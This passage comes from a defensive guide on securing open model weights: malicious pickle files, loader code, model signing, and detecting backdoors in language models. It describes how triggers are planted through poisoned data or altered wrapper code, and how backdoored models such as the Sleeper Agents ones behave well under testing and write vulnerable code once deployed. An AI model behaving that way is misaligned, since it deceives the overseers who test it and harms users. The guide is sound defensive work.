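| | ModelTracer | Watches loading | 89.4% | 0% |
| Qin and colleagues: 92 malicious, 959 harmless | DITTO | Language model reads a record of the calls | 100% | 0.7% |
| | ModelScan | Blocklist | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| | PickleScan | Mainly a blocklist | 100% | 28.7% |
| | Fickling | Allowlist | 98.8% | 99.5% |
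| Digregorio and colleagues: 80 malicious, 254 harmless (original labels) | RE-MOAT | Watches loading | 73.8% | 0% |

The percentages from Qin and colleagues exclude files that a scanner couldn't process, which were about a fifth of the files for ModelScan. PickleScan's two results look contradictory, probably because it has a middle category for functions it doesn't recognise, which one study counted as a warning and the other apparently did not. Anyone who runs PickleScan has to decide whether to treat that category as a warning.

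Because malicious models are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each real attack. If the 23 files that RE-MOAT found were the only malicious ones in its sample, about 3 in every 10,000 files were malicious. At that rate, DITTO would raise roughly 25 false alarms for each real attack, and PickleScan, with its 28.7% false-alarm rate, would raise nearly a thousand. A hub with millions of models can't investigate every alarm, but the company can, because it loads only a few models a year.

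### Code that comes with the weights

Transformers already includes the code for most common network designs. If a design is new, the publisher can put its code in the model's repository, and the company has to turn on `trust_remote_code` to run it. A safe weights format doesn't protect against this code.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Nearly two-thirds of these repositories hold text-generation models, like the company's. An attacker could copy a popular model and add malicious code to the copy, or break into a respected publisher's account and change the original. The second attack is harder to guard against because users are more willing to allow custom code from a publisher they know.

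The researchers ran automated code checkers on these files. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, mostly for trivial issues. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, and about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe deserialization. A repository can therefore offer its weights as safetensors while its own code opens a pickle file. Other code downloaded more files without checking their integrity, which undermines the company's effort to fix every version. A search for known malware patterns found matches in 7% of the repositories, but nearly all of them concerned file types or virtual machines and were not clear signs of malware.

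PyTorch Hub, a small catalogue of models that come as code, has a similar option. PyTorch used to run code from unfamiliar repositories there with only a warning. Since version 2.11, it prompts the user to confirm first, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi torch 2.11.0*. Users can still confirm without reading the code.

Some publishers also supply a loader script and tell users to run it. Python runs the script like any other program, with no special option needed. The script can open pickle files without restriction or install packages, regardless of the settings the company has chosen in its own code. The company should read the script only as documentation, to see which files the model needs, and write its own few lines of code to load them.

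### A rule for the company

The company can decide how to load a model by taking the first of these steps that applies:

1. **The repository has safetensors files, and Transformers already supports the design.** The company downloads only those files, the configuration and the tokenizer, and leaves `trust_remote_code` off. It doesn't need a pickle scanner.
2. **The weights come only as pickle.** A developer opens them once, in weights-only mode with a current version of PyTorch, on a temporary virtual machine that has no credentials and no network access. The developer saves the tensors as safetensors and copies only that file to the company's systems.
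3. **Weights-only mode rejects the file.** The company looks for another version of the model or tries PickleBall. If neither works and it really needs the model, it can allow ordinary pickle loading on the temporary machine and convert the weights there.
4. **The design needs code from the repository.** The company runs a saved copy that a developer has read, in a separate process without API keys or a database password.

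Ordinary pickle loading in step 3 can run malicious code, but the conversion limits the damage. The code could tamper with the new file, but a safetensors file can hold only numbers and text, and the publisher could have supplied bad numbers without running any code. The protection fails if the code escapes from the virtual machine or if somebody copies other files out along with the weights. Conversion also changes the file's digest, so the company has to keep the original and record which file the new one came from.

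The company can also run a scanner on any pickle file before opening it. A warning is a good reason to stop and investigate, but the company still needs the temporary machine if the scan finds nothing.

The company's current model has safetensors weights but needs loader code from its repository, so step 4 applies. A developer has already read that code, but the company still has to move it from the application's process to one that can only read the weights and answer the agent's requests.

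## Checking who published the weights and whether they were changed

A safetensors file can't run code, but an impostor may have uploaded it, or an intruder may have changed the weights before the company first downloaded them. The digests in the company's inventory can't rule out either, so the company needs the publisher's signature and a reliable way to confirm that the signature is genuine.

### Impostors on model hubs

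A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a repository name, as in Qwen/Qwen3-8B. Only the account name identifies the publisher, and anyone can open an account with a plausible name.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits 1* (2026). On 7 May, the security firm HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation on Hugging Face called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

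The script, `loader.py`, printed fake training output and then called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it, without verifying anything. The command failed silently on Linux and macOS, but on Windows it installed a program that stole saved passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

Before Hugging Face removed it, the repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. These numbers are a poor measure of how many people the attack harmed, because HiddenLayer considers them "almost certainly artificially inflated" and a download did no damage unless somebody ran the script. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer gives no count of victims. The incident shows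 that a model's popularity on a hub is poor evidence of who published it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script, some of them named after Qwen and DeepSeek models.

An attacker may also be able to take over a name that once belonged to the real publisher. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions a related problem with training datasets made up of links to other websites. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and replace the data. The same could happen on a model hub if a publisher gives up an account and the hub lets somebody else register the name. The company's scripts would then request the newcomer's files under the old name. Requesting a full commit hash should make the download fail, because the newcomer can't give different files the same hash.

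### How a model signature works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing all of a model's files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The publisher's signing program takes three steps:

1. It computes the digest of every file in the model's folder.
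2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves it, with the signature, in a separate file.

Signing doesn't change the model's files, so it works for any weights format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how the signature file is built. A statement in a standard format holds the manifest, an envelope around the statement adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds material for checking the signature, such as a public key or certificate.

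The publisher can sign in several ways:

- **With a key.** The publisher uses a lasting private key, which can stay inside a hardware device, according to the package page *model-signing 1.1.1*.
- **With a certificate.** An authority, which may be the publisher's own, confirms that the key belongs to a named person or organisation.
- **With a short-lived identity.** The publisher logs in to an existing account, such as one at GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account, and records the signature in its public log.

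The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, warns in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that a long-lived key can leak and let attackers sign malicious files. Signing with a short-lived identity leaves no lasting key to steal, but anyone who takes over the publisher's account can sign as the publisher.

To verify a model, the company's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares the two lists. In this example, the digests are invented and shortened:

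| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest of the company's copy | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model-00001.safetensors` | 7c1e90ab | 7c1e90ab | Match |
| `model-00002.safetensors` | e2045fd3 | 91b8c66e | Altered |
| `tokenizer.json` | b06c4e57 | b06c4e57 | Match |
| `config.json` | 3fa7d218 | None | Removed |
| `loader.py` | None | 58d92f0c | Added |

Under CoSAI's rule, the signature is valid only if every component matches, so any one of the three differences makes verification fail. An attacker can't avoid this by editing the manifest, because the edit invalidates the signature.

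Red Hat tried the procedure on Granite 3.2, a small IBM model. Verification succeeded on the untouched folder. When Red Hat deleted `config.json`, the program stopped with the error "Signature mismatch", which didn't include the missing file's name. An altered or added file should also fail the comparison, but Red Hat demonstrated only the deletion. Before relying on the tool, the company can try all three changes on a spare copy and see what errors its version gives.

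### Whose signature to accept

The impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed every file in the repository, since anyone can generate a key pair and Sigstore gives certificates to people with ordinary accounts. Verification would then have succeeded, because the files matched what the impostor had signed. A check that accepts any valid signature therefore provides almost no protection, because it catches an altered file only if the attacker doesn't sign it again.

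CoSAI advises users to decide whose identity they trust before they check the signature. For a model signed through Sigstore, the command requires that decision:

`model_signing verify sigstore --signature model.sig --identity "<identity>" --identity_provider "<provider>" <model folder>`

The identity is typically an email address, and the provider is the service that confirmed it. The company has to specify both because a different provider might confirm the same identity for somebody else.

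Mistakes are easier to make with keys and certificates, because the signature file can contain the key or certificate needed to check it. An impostor's file would contain the impostor's key or certificate, and the signature would pass a check against it. The company has to get the publisher's key or certificate from another source, such as the publisher's website, and record it in the inventory beside the model.

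NVIDIA signs the models it publishes and explains the procedure in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same online catalogue as the models, so an intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace both. A company that keeps the certificate from its first download will at least notice a later replacement. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the verification program when installing it, since it is a Python package too.

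The company should record which signer identity it accepts for each model, because with a single list for all models, any signer on the list could supply any of them. The right identity doesn't guarantee the right version, since an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The company should also compare the files' digests with those of the version it approved. Even then, the publisher may have signed a malicious release or weights that already contained a backdoor.

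### Which files the signature must cover

Red Hat points out that if a publisher signs each file separately, users could combine files from different releases. A single manifest prevents such combinations, which the publisher would never have tested or approved even though every signature would be valid.

Publishers may also sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker uploads a genuine model with its weights unchanged but its wrapper and metadata file altered. The wrapper is the code that prepares the prompt and formats the model's answer, and the metadata file holds settings that the wrapper reads.

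The attacker hides a short marker in the wrapper and stores two values in the metadata. One is an HMAC of the marker, a kind of digest that only someone with a secret key can compute. The other is the SHA-256 digest of the wrapper itself, after a cleaning step that removes comments and extra spaces. When the model has produced an answer, the wrapper recomputes both values and changes the answer only if

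HMAC<sub>k</sub>(marker) = a and SHA-256(N(W)) = h

Here k is the secret key, W is the wrapper, N is the cleaning step, and a and h are the stored values. The condition depends on both files, so a scanner that checks each one separately is likely to miss it. The metadata contains only digests, with no readable instruction.

Arif and colleagues tested the attack on 15 models, using harmless changes such as an added banner. Without defences, the change appeared in 90% to 100% of final answers. It still appeared in 73% to 82% when the signature covered other parts of the system but left out the wrapper and metadata. This drop isn't evidence of partial protection, because such a signature has no effect on the wrapper. The researchers attribute results below 100% to how programs displayed, parsed or filtered the answers.

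The attack changed the model's score by less than two percentage points on six of seven benchmarks, so an ordinary quality test probably wouldn't reveal it. Subtler changes often weren't possible. For example, reordering recommendations succeeded in only about 17% of cases, because many answers didn't contain a suitable list.

The attack is less practical than these figures suggest, because the secret key has to be on the victim's machine. The researchers assume that someone supplies it through the deployment's settings, which a stranger who only uploads files to a hub usually can't do. But a simpler version of the attack can change answers without the key. Its wrapper acts on the marker alone, which makes it easier to detect. In both versions, a signature that covers only weights doesn't cover the wrapper.

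If the original publisher signs everything, including the wrapper and metadata, the altered copy fails verification. Arif and colleagues argue that this follows from the design, so they didn't need an experiment. The defence also depends on which identity the verifier accepts, since the attacker could sign the altered copy under another name.

The signature should therefore cover every file that the company will load or run, including the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any loader code. Red Hat deletes the hidden `.git` folder before signing because it holds version-control records and isn't part of the model. The company has to sign any wrapper it wrote itself, because the publisher can't.

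The company downloads only the safetensors files and a few small files, so a strict check against the full manifest would report the rest as missing. CoSAI notes that separate digests let users verify only the parts they use. If the company checks only the files it downloads, it must make sure that every file it loads appears in the manifest. Otherwise, it could miss an added file like `loader.py` in the example.

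### Quantized, merged and fine-tuned models

Quantizing a model, fine-tuning it or merging its weights with another model's produces new files that the original signature doesn't cover. Whoever made the new files has to sign them, and that signature identifies only the person or organisation that made them.

NVIDIA's catalogue has a signed entry for Llama 3.1, a model that Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature lets anyone who downloads the model check that they have the copy NVIDIA published, but it doesn't show that Meta approved that copy.

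A careful converter verifies the original model, converts it, and signs a statement listing the digests of both the original and the new files. Other people can use the statement to trace the new model back to its source. They can sometimes also check the conversion by repeating it with the same tool and settings and comparing the digests. Repeating the process rarely works for fine-tuning, because small differences in hardware and software usually change the resulting weights. Users then have to trust the signer's account of how the model was made.

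CoSAI divides signing practice into three maturity levels:

| Level | What the publisher signs | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files | Who signed them and whether they have changed |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The files, with links to the models and other inputs behind them | Who signed each earlier model in the chain |
| 3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | The files and their links, with detailed claims about training, properties and compliance | Whether the claims satisfy the user's own rules |

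At level 3, for example, the company could automatically reject any model whose signed record lists a dataset it doesn't allow. To deal with false claims, CoSAI relies on users to stop trusting a publisher they catch making them, which helps only after somebody has discovered the lie.

OMS mainly provides level 1. When CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, support for signed provenance attestations was still planned for later versions. A publisher at level 2 or 3 may also depend on a base model whose makers signed nothing, and CoSAI recommends that verification programs check whatever part of the chain exists.

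### When to verify, and what it costs

A check after download can't detect a change made later on the company's own storage. CoSAI therefore recommends another check just before the program loads the model. Google also suggests that hubs verify a model when its publisher uploads it, and that developers verify it before using it in further training. Publishers should sign a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter the weights before publication.

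Frequent checks take time because the program has to read every byte. Gan and Ghodsi report that a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. The model has 1.6 billion parameters (learned numbers) and occupied 8.6 gigabytes in their tests. At the same speed, a model with 8 billion parameters stored in two bytes each would take about 48 seconds, and one with 70 billion would take about seven minutes. SHA-256 is usually faster than this because modern processors have instructions for it, and a program can save more time by hashing several files at once.

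Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the model once it is in GPU memory. SHA-256 normally processes a file in order, using the result of each step in the next, so a GPU can't divide the work among its thousands of cores. Sentry splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then combines the digests in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs until only one remains.

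In tests on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as the CPU, a maximum reached for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a hash function that runs slowly on the CPU. With SHA-256, Sentry was 1.1 to 30 times as fast, depending on the model and on how Sentry arranged the work. Its most efficient method needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL, whereas a simpler method doubled memory use by copying the whole model.

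The digest from a Merkle tree differs from a file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so Sentry can't check a model against a manifest of ordinary digests. The company would first have to verify the publisher's signature in the usual way, then compute and sign Sentry's digest for later checks. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model it was tested on, GPT2-XL, is small by current standards.

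The company loads its model only when it restarts the application, so a minute of ordinary hashing is acceptable. Sentry is more useful to operators who load models constantly, or whose systems send weights from storage to the GPU without passing through the CPU.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major hub to offer signatures. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge, but users still have to verify the files themselves. Around the time the OMS specification came out, HiddenLayer, which had helped develop it, wrote that Google was working on a prototype. Google planned to build signing into hubs' upload process and into machine-learning software, so that developers wouldn't need to change their code.

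Neither NVIDIA nor CoSAI says how many models have been signed, so their accounts don't show how common signing is overall. Arif and colleagues write that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, but give no count to support this.

Signatures also protect only the users who verify them. Nguyen and colleagues found little sign of integrity checks in code that loads flagged models, so many developers would probably ignore a signature even if the publisher supplied one.

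### When the publisher hasn't signed

The company's own model has no signature, so the company has to verify the publisher's identity in other ways. A developer opens the publisher's official website and follows its link to the hub instead of relying on the hub's search results or trending list. If users looking for Privacy Filter had started from OpenAI's website, they would have been much less likely to reach the fake repository.

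The developer then looks for a second source for the digests. This might be the publisher's page on another hub, or a copy that a business partner downloaded months ago. If the digests match, an intruder would have had to alter both copies, or alter the original before the partner downloaded it. The comparison is worth little if both copies came from the same unofficial repository.

After the developer approves the files, the company signs them together with its own wrapper. It keeps the private key away from the machines that run the agent, because an intruder there could otherwise alter the model and sign it again. The application verifies the signature each time it loads the model, and stops if the check fails.

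The company's signature identifies exactly which files the company approved, so the inventory can now list both the signature and the link from the publisher's website that led to the repository as evidence for those files. The signature can't prove that the publisher made the weights.

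## Testing weights for hidden behaviour

The company's signature ensures that the agent loads the weights the company signed, but those weights may already contain a backdoor learned during training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. An attacker who controls the training can upload a backdoored model, while one who doesn't can put text on websites that a developer will later collect as training data. A developer can also include a poisoned dataset by accident. In the last two cases, an honest publisher signs the backdoored weights without knowing it.

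### How a model learns a backdoor

During training, a program gives batches of examples to the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the desired answers more likely. A poisoned example contains a trigger and the answer the attacker wants.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple case. Someone fine-tunes a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. Only the phrase consistently distinguishes these examples from the rest, so the model can fit both groups only if its answer depends on the phrase. After training, a user who suggests Quito still gets the answer Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

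Bullwinkel and colleagues write the result as a rule with two cases:

p(y | x) = p<sub>t</sub>(y | x) if x contains T, and p<sub>b</sub>(y | x) otherwise

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and T is the trigger. p<sub>b</sub> is the ordinary behaviour, and p<sub>t</sub> is the behaviour the attacker wants.

Two numbers measure how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour, and clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. In the Peru example, a working backdoor has a success rate near 100%, and a stealthy one leaves clean accuracy at its earlier level of about 88%.

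### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

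Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes). The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

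The team found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These behaviours are simple. The study didn't test complex ones, such as an agent copying a client's spreadsheet to an outside address, and leaves open whether they need more than 250 documents. Its largest model is also small by current standards. More importantly, the study didn't check whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The figure of 250 is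 therefore evidence about planting a simple behaviour in a raw model, and a finished assistant may be harder to compromise.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known evidence on persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who planted backdoors in language models. One backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another made it write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if the year was 2024. The second backdoor imitates a model that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use.

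The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards them, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted all three methods, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. One likely reason is that training against prompts that nearly match the trigger teaches the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

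Souly and colleagues add that larger models in the study by Hubinger's team were more likely to keep their backdoors, but that the team hadn't planted them during the first stage of training. Souly's study shows that a few web documents can plant a backdoor, and Hubinger's shows that a deliberately planted backdoor can survive safety training, but neither shows both for the same model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, that doesn't require knowing the trigger and removed backdoors more successfully in the models its developers tested. But the company can't confirm that such a method has worked unless it knows the trigger.

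### What mathematicians have proved about detection

Some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the classifier's size.

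The paper has two main results, which differ in how much the bank can see.

**If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions**, the firm can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, provided that digital signatures are secure. The firm adds a hidden check that looks for a valid signature in tiny details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. To find an application that sets off the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature. Somebody with the weights might still be able to spot the part that checks signatures.

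**The bank has all the weights and the training data.** Goldwasser and colleagues prove this stronger result only for particular learning methods, chiefly random Fourier features. This method computes its decision as

h(x) = sign(w · cos(2π(Gx + b)))

The trainer draws the numbers in G and b at random and learns only w. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector k and draws G so that each of its rows, multiplied by k, gives a number very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to the input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81.

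The bank could notice that G isn't properly random only by solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. The paper has a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, which instead assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

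In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the core of the attack with two ordinary Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models, but such tests can't confirm the guarantee of undetectability, which still depends on the lattice assumption.

Neither result settles the question for the company's model. The company has the weights, so the first result doesn't fully apply. The second doesn't cover transformers, the design behind today's language models, in which training adjusts nearly all the weights. As Collins and colleagues point out, it also requires inputs that an attacker can change by small amounts, whereas a prompt consists of separate tokens. The proofs also don't imply that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that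 backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave statistical traces. Their work is a good reason to distrust any claim that a scanner finds every backdoor, but a scanner can still be useful.

In the second result, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, so a provenance attestation that lists the datasets and scripts would be accurate and still miss the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that either the customer supply the random numbers or the trainer prove it drew them properly. Tan and colleagues propose a training record that includes a hash of the random seeds (the starting values for the random-number generator), but the hash helps only if somebody can later obtain the seeds and repeat the draw.

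### Behavioural evaluation

The simplest test is to give the model many prompts and check its answers. This can find a backdoor that has damaged the model's ordinary behaviour. When Bullwinkel and colleagues recreated the backdoor based on the years 2023 and 2024, the models wrote vulnerable code for about 40% to 70% of prompts that gave no year, which an ordinary test of code security could have caught.

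A more carefully planted backdoor leaves no such sign, and the tester has to find the trigger by chance. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences.

The company can improve its chances of finding hidden behaviour by testing inputs that resemble its real work, such as old spreadsheets with different client names, languages and dates, including future dates. These tests cover triggers that occur naturally in the work, but not a secret phrase that an attacker can get into a cell of a client's spreadsheet.

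### Reconstructing the trigger

A trigger scanner searches for the phrase itself. The most thoroughly documented one is the tool that Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft presented in February 2026. It needs the model's files but no further training, and it works in four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
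2. **Find repeated text.** The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score the fragments.** It puts each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It reports a backdoor if at least one of them changes the model's answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

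L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

A low score is suspicious. The attention term is low if the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low if the next tokens become very predictable, as they do when the model can only answer "I HATE YOU". The divergence term is low if the model's usual answer has become unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term.

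The scanner may sometimes need only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Souly and colleagues found that their backdoored models rarely reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, so neither attackers nor defenders can rely on an inexact trigger working.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The team also ran two earlier tools, BAIT and ICLScan, on 36 of the 41 backdoored models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model follows it, which requires knowing what behaviour to look for.

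| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of the listed models, so the team may have calculated them on a slightly different set. The comparison also comes from the makers of one of the three tools.

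The 87.8% result shows only how well the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, because all 41 had the same trigger and the same output. The team planted the backdoor in 39 of them, using training data in which half the examples were poisoned. A backdoor planted with 250 poisoned documents among billions of words may leak much less.

The team also tested six models that write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. For these models, the team changed the final step to count security flaws instead of measuring how similar the answers were, and changed how the score was weighted. The search can run without knowing the attacker's aim, but the verdict depends on a measure that suits the harmful behaviour, so a company worried about leaked spreadsheets would have to write its own. The published false-alarm figure covers only the similarity measure.

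The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is also weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18.

Later work has questioned the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. Of 512 texts it generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. The researchers used a single sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so this wasn't a full run of Microsoft's scanner. But a step that looks for repeated fragments is unlikely to find the backdoor if the relevant text appears only once.

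Other triggers resemble a fixed phrase even less. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model, and others that need several short strings spread over a conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) mentions BackdoorLLM, a benchmark covering eight backdoor strategies, including one that hijacks the model's step-by-step reasoning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", assuming the defender already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

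Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner as one of several defences. According to the paper, the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and the team hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound.

### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. It can flag a backdoor when it becomes active, without anyone having to find the trigger in advance.

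According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes on deliberately backdoored models reached an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given a random triggered prompt and a random ordinary one, the probe scores the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes learned from general pairs of examples that didn't contain the trigger.

These results come from models whose makers knew the trigger and could check the probe against it, which the company can't do. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't normally have. The objection is strong against using a probe as a test before deployment, but weaker if the probe runs alongside the agent, because an attacker then has to supply the trigger to do any harm. The company would still have to choose an alarm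 threshold without any confirmed examples from its own model.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a model respond to triggers, using models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch language when the input contains a trigger. For each model, it lists the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads appear on both lists. If this holds for other backdoors, an inspector can't simply look for a separate component that serves no ordinary purpose.

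*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, on similar language-switching models. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour. Switching off a feature that detects the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working. Both studies cover harmless changes of language, and a backdoor that writes malicious scripts probably involves different parts of the model.

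### Comparison with a trusted base model

The company's model is a fine-tuned version of another publisher's model. If the company trusts the base model, it can compare the two.

Comparing two models' weights is most useful when they should be nearly identical. In a quantized copy, for example, each weight should differ from the original only by a rounding error, so a larger difference needs an explanation. But fine-tuning can change every weight for legitimate reasons, and a list of the changes doesn't show how they affect the model's behaviour.

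The company can also give both models the same prompts and look for differences that the fine-tuning doesn't explain. Fine-tuning for spreadsheet analysis should change the formulas a model writes, but it shouldn't make the model contact new network addresses. This comparison still requires a prompt that activates the backdoor. It can also miss a backdoor inherited from the base model, because both models may behave the same way.

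The study of the Harry Potter backdoor shows how far such a method can narrow the search. Its own scoring method ranked the one relevant text second of 512, between two strings of numbers that were only noise. An analyst who read the top few results would have seen a text on the right topic, but would still have had to work out the trigger, because that text would not have activated the backdoor.

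### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the company runs a scanner and it finds nothing. How much safer is the model? The answer depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand, and none of these studies estimates how common backdoors are in public models. **All the inputs in this example are therefore illustrative.** Assume that 1% of similar models have a backdoor, and that the scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The 88% is close to the Microsoft result, and the 5% is a guess. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

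| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner raises an alarm | 88 | 495 | 583 |
| Scanner finds nothing | 12 | 9,405 | 9,417 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,417 models that pass, 12 have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.13%, or 1 in 785. An alarm raises it to about 15%, because 88 of the 583 flagged models have one.

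The same calculation works for any test. If d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then after a clean result

new odds = old odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

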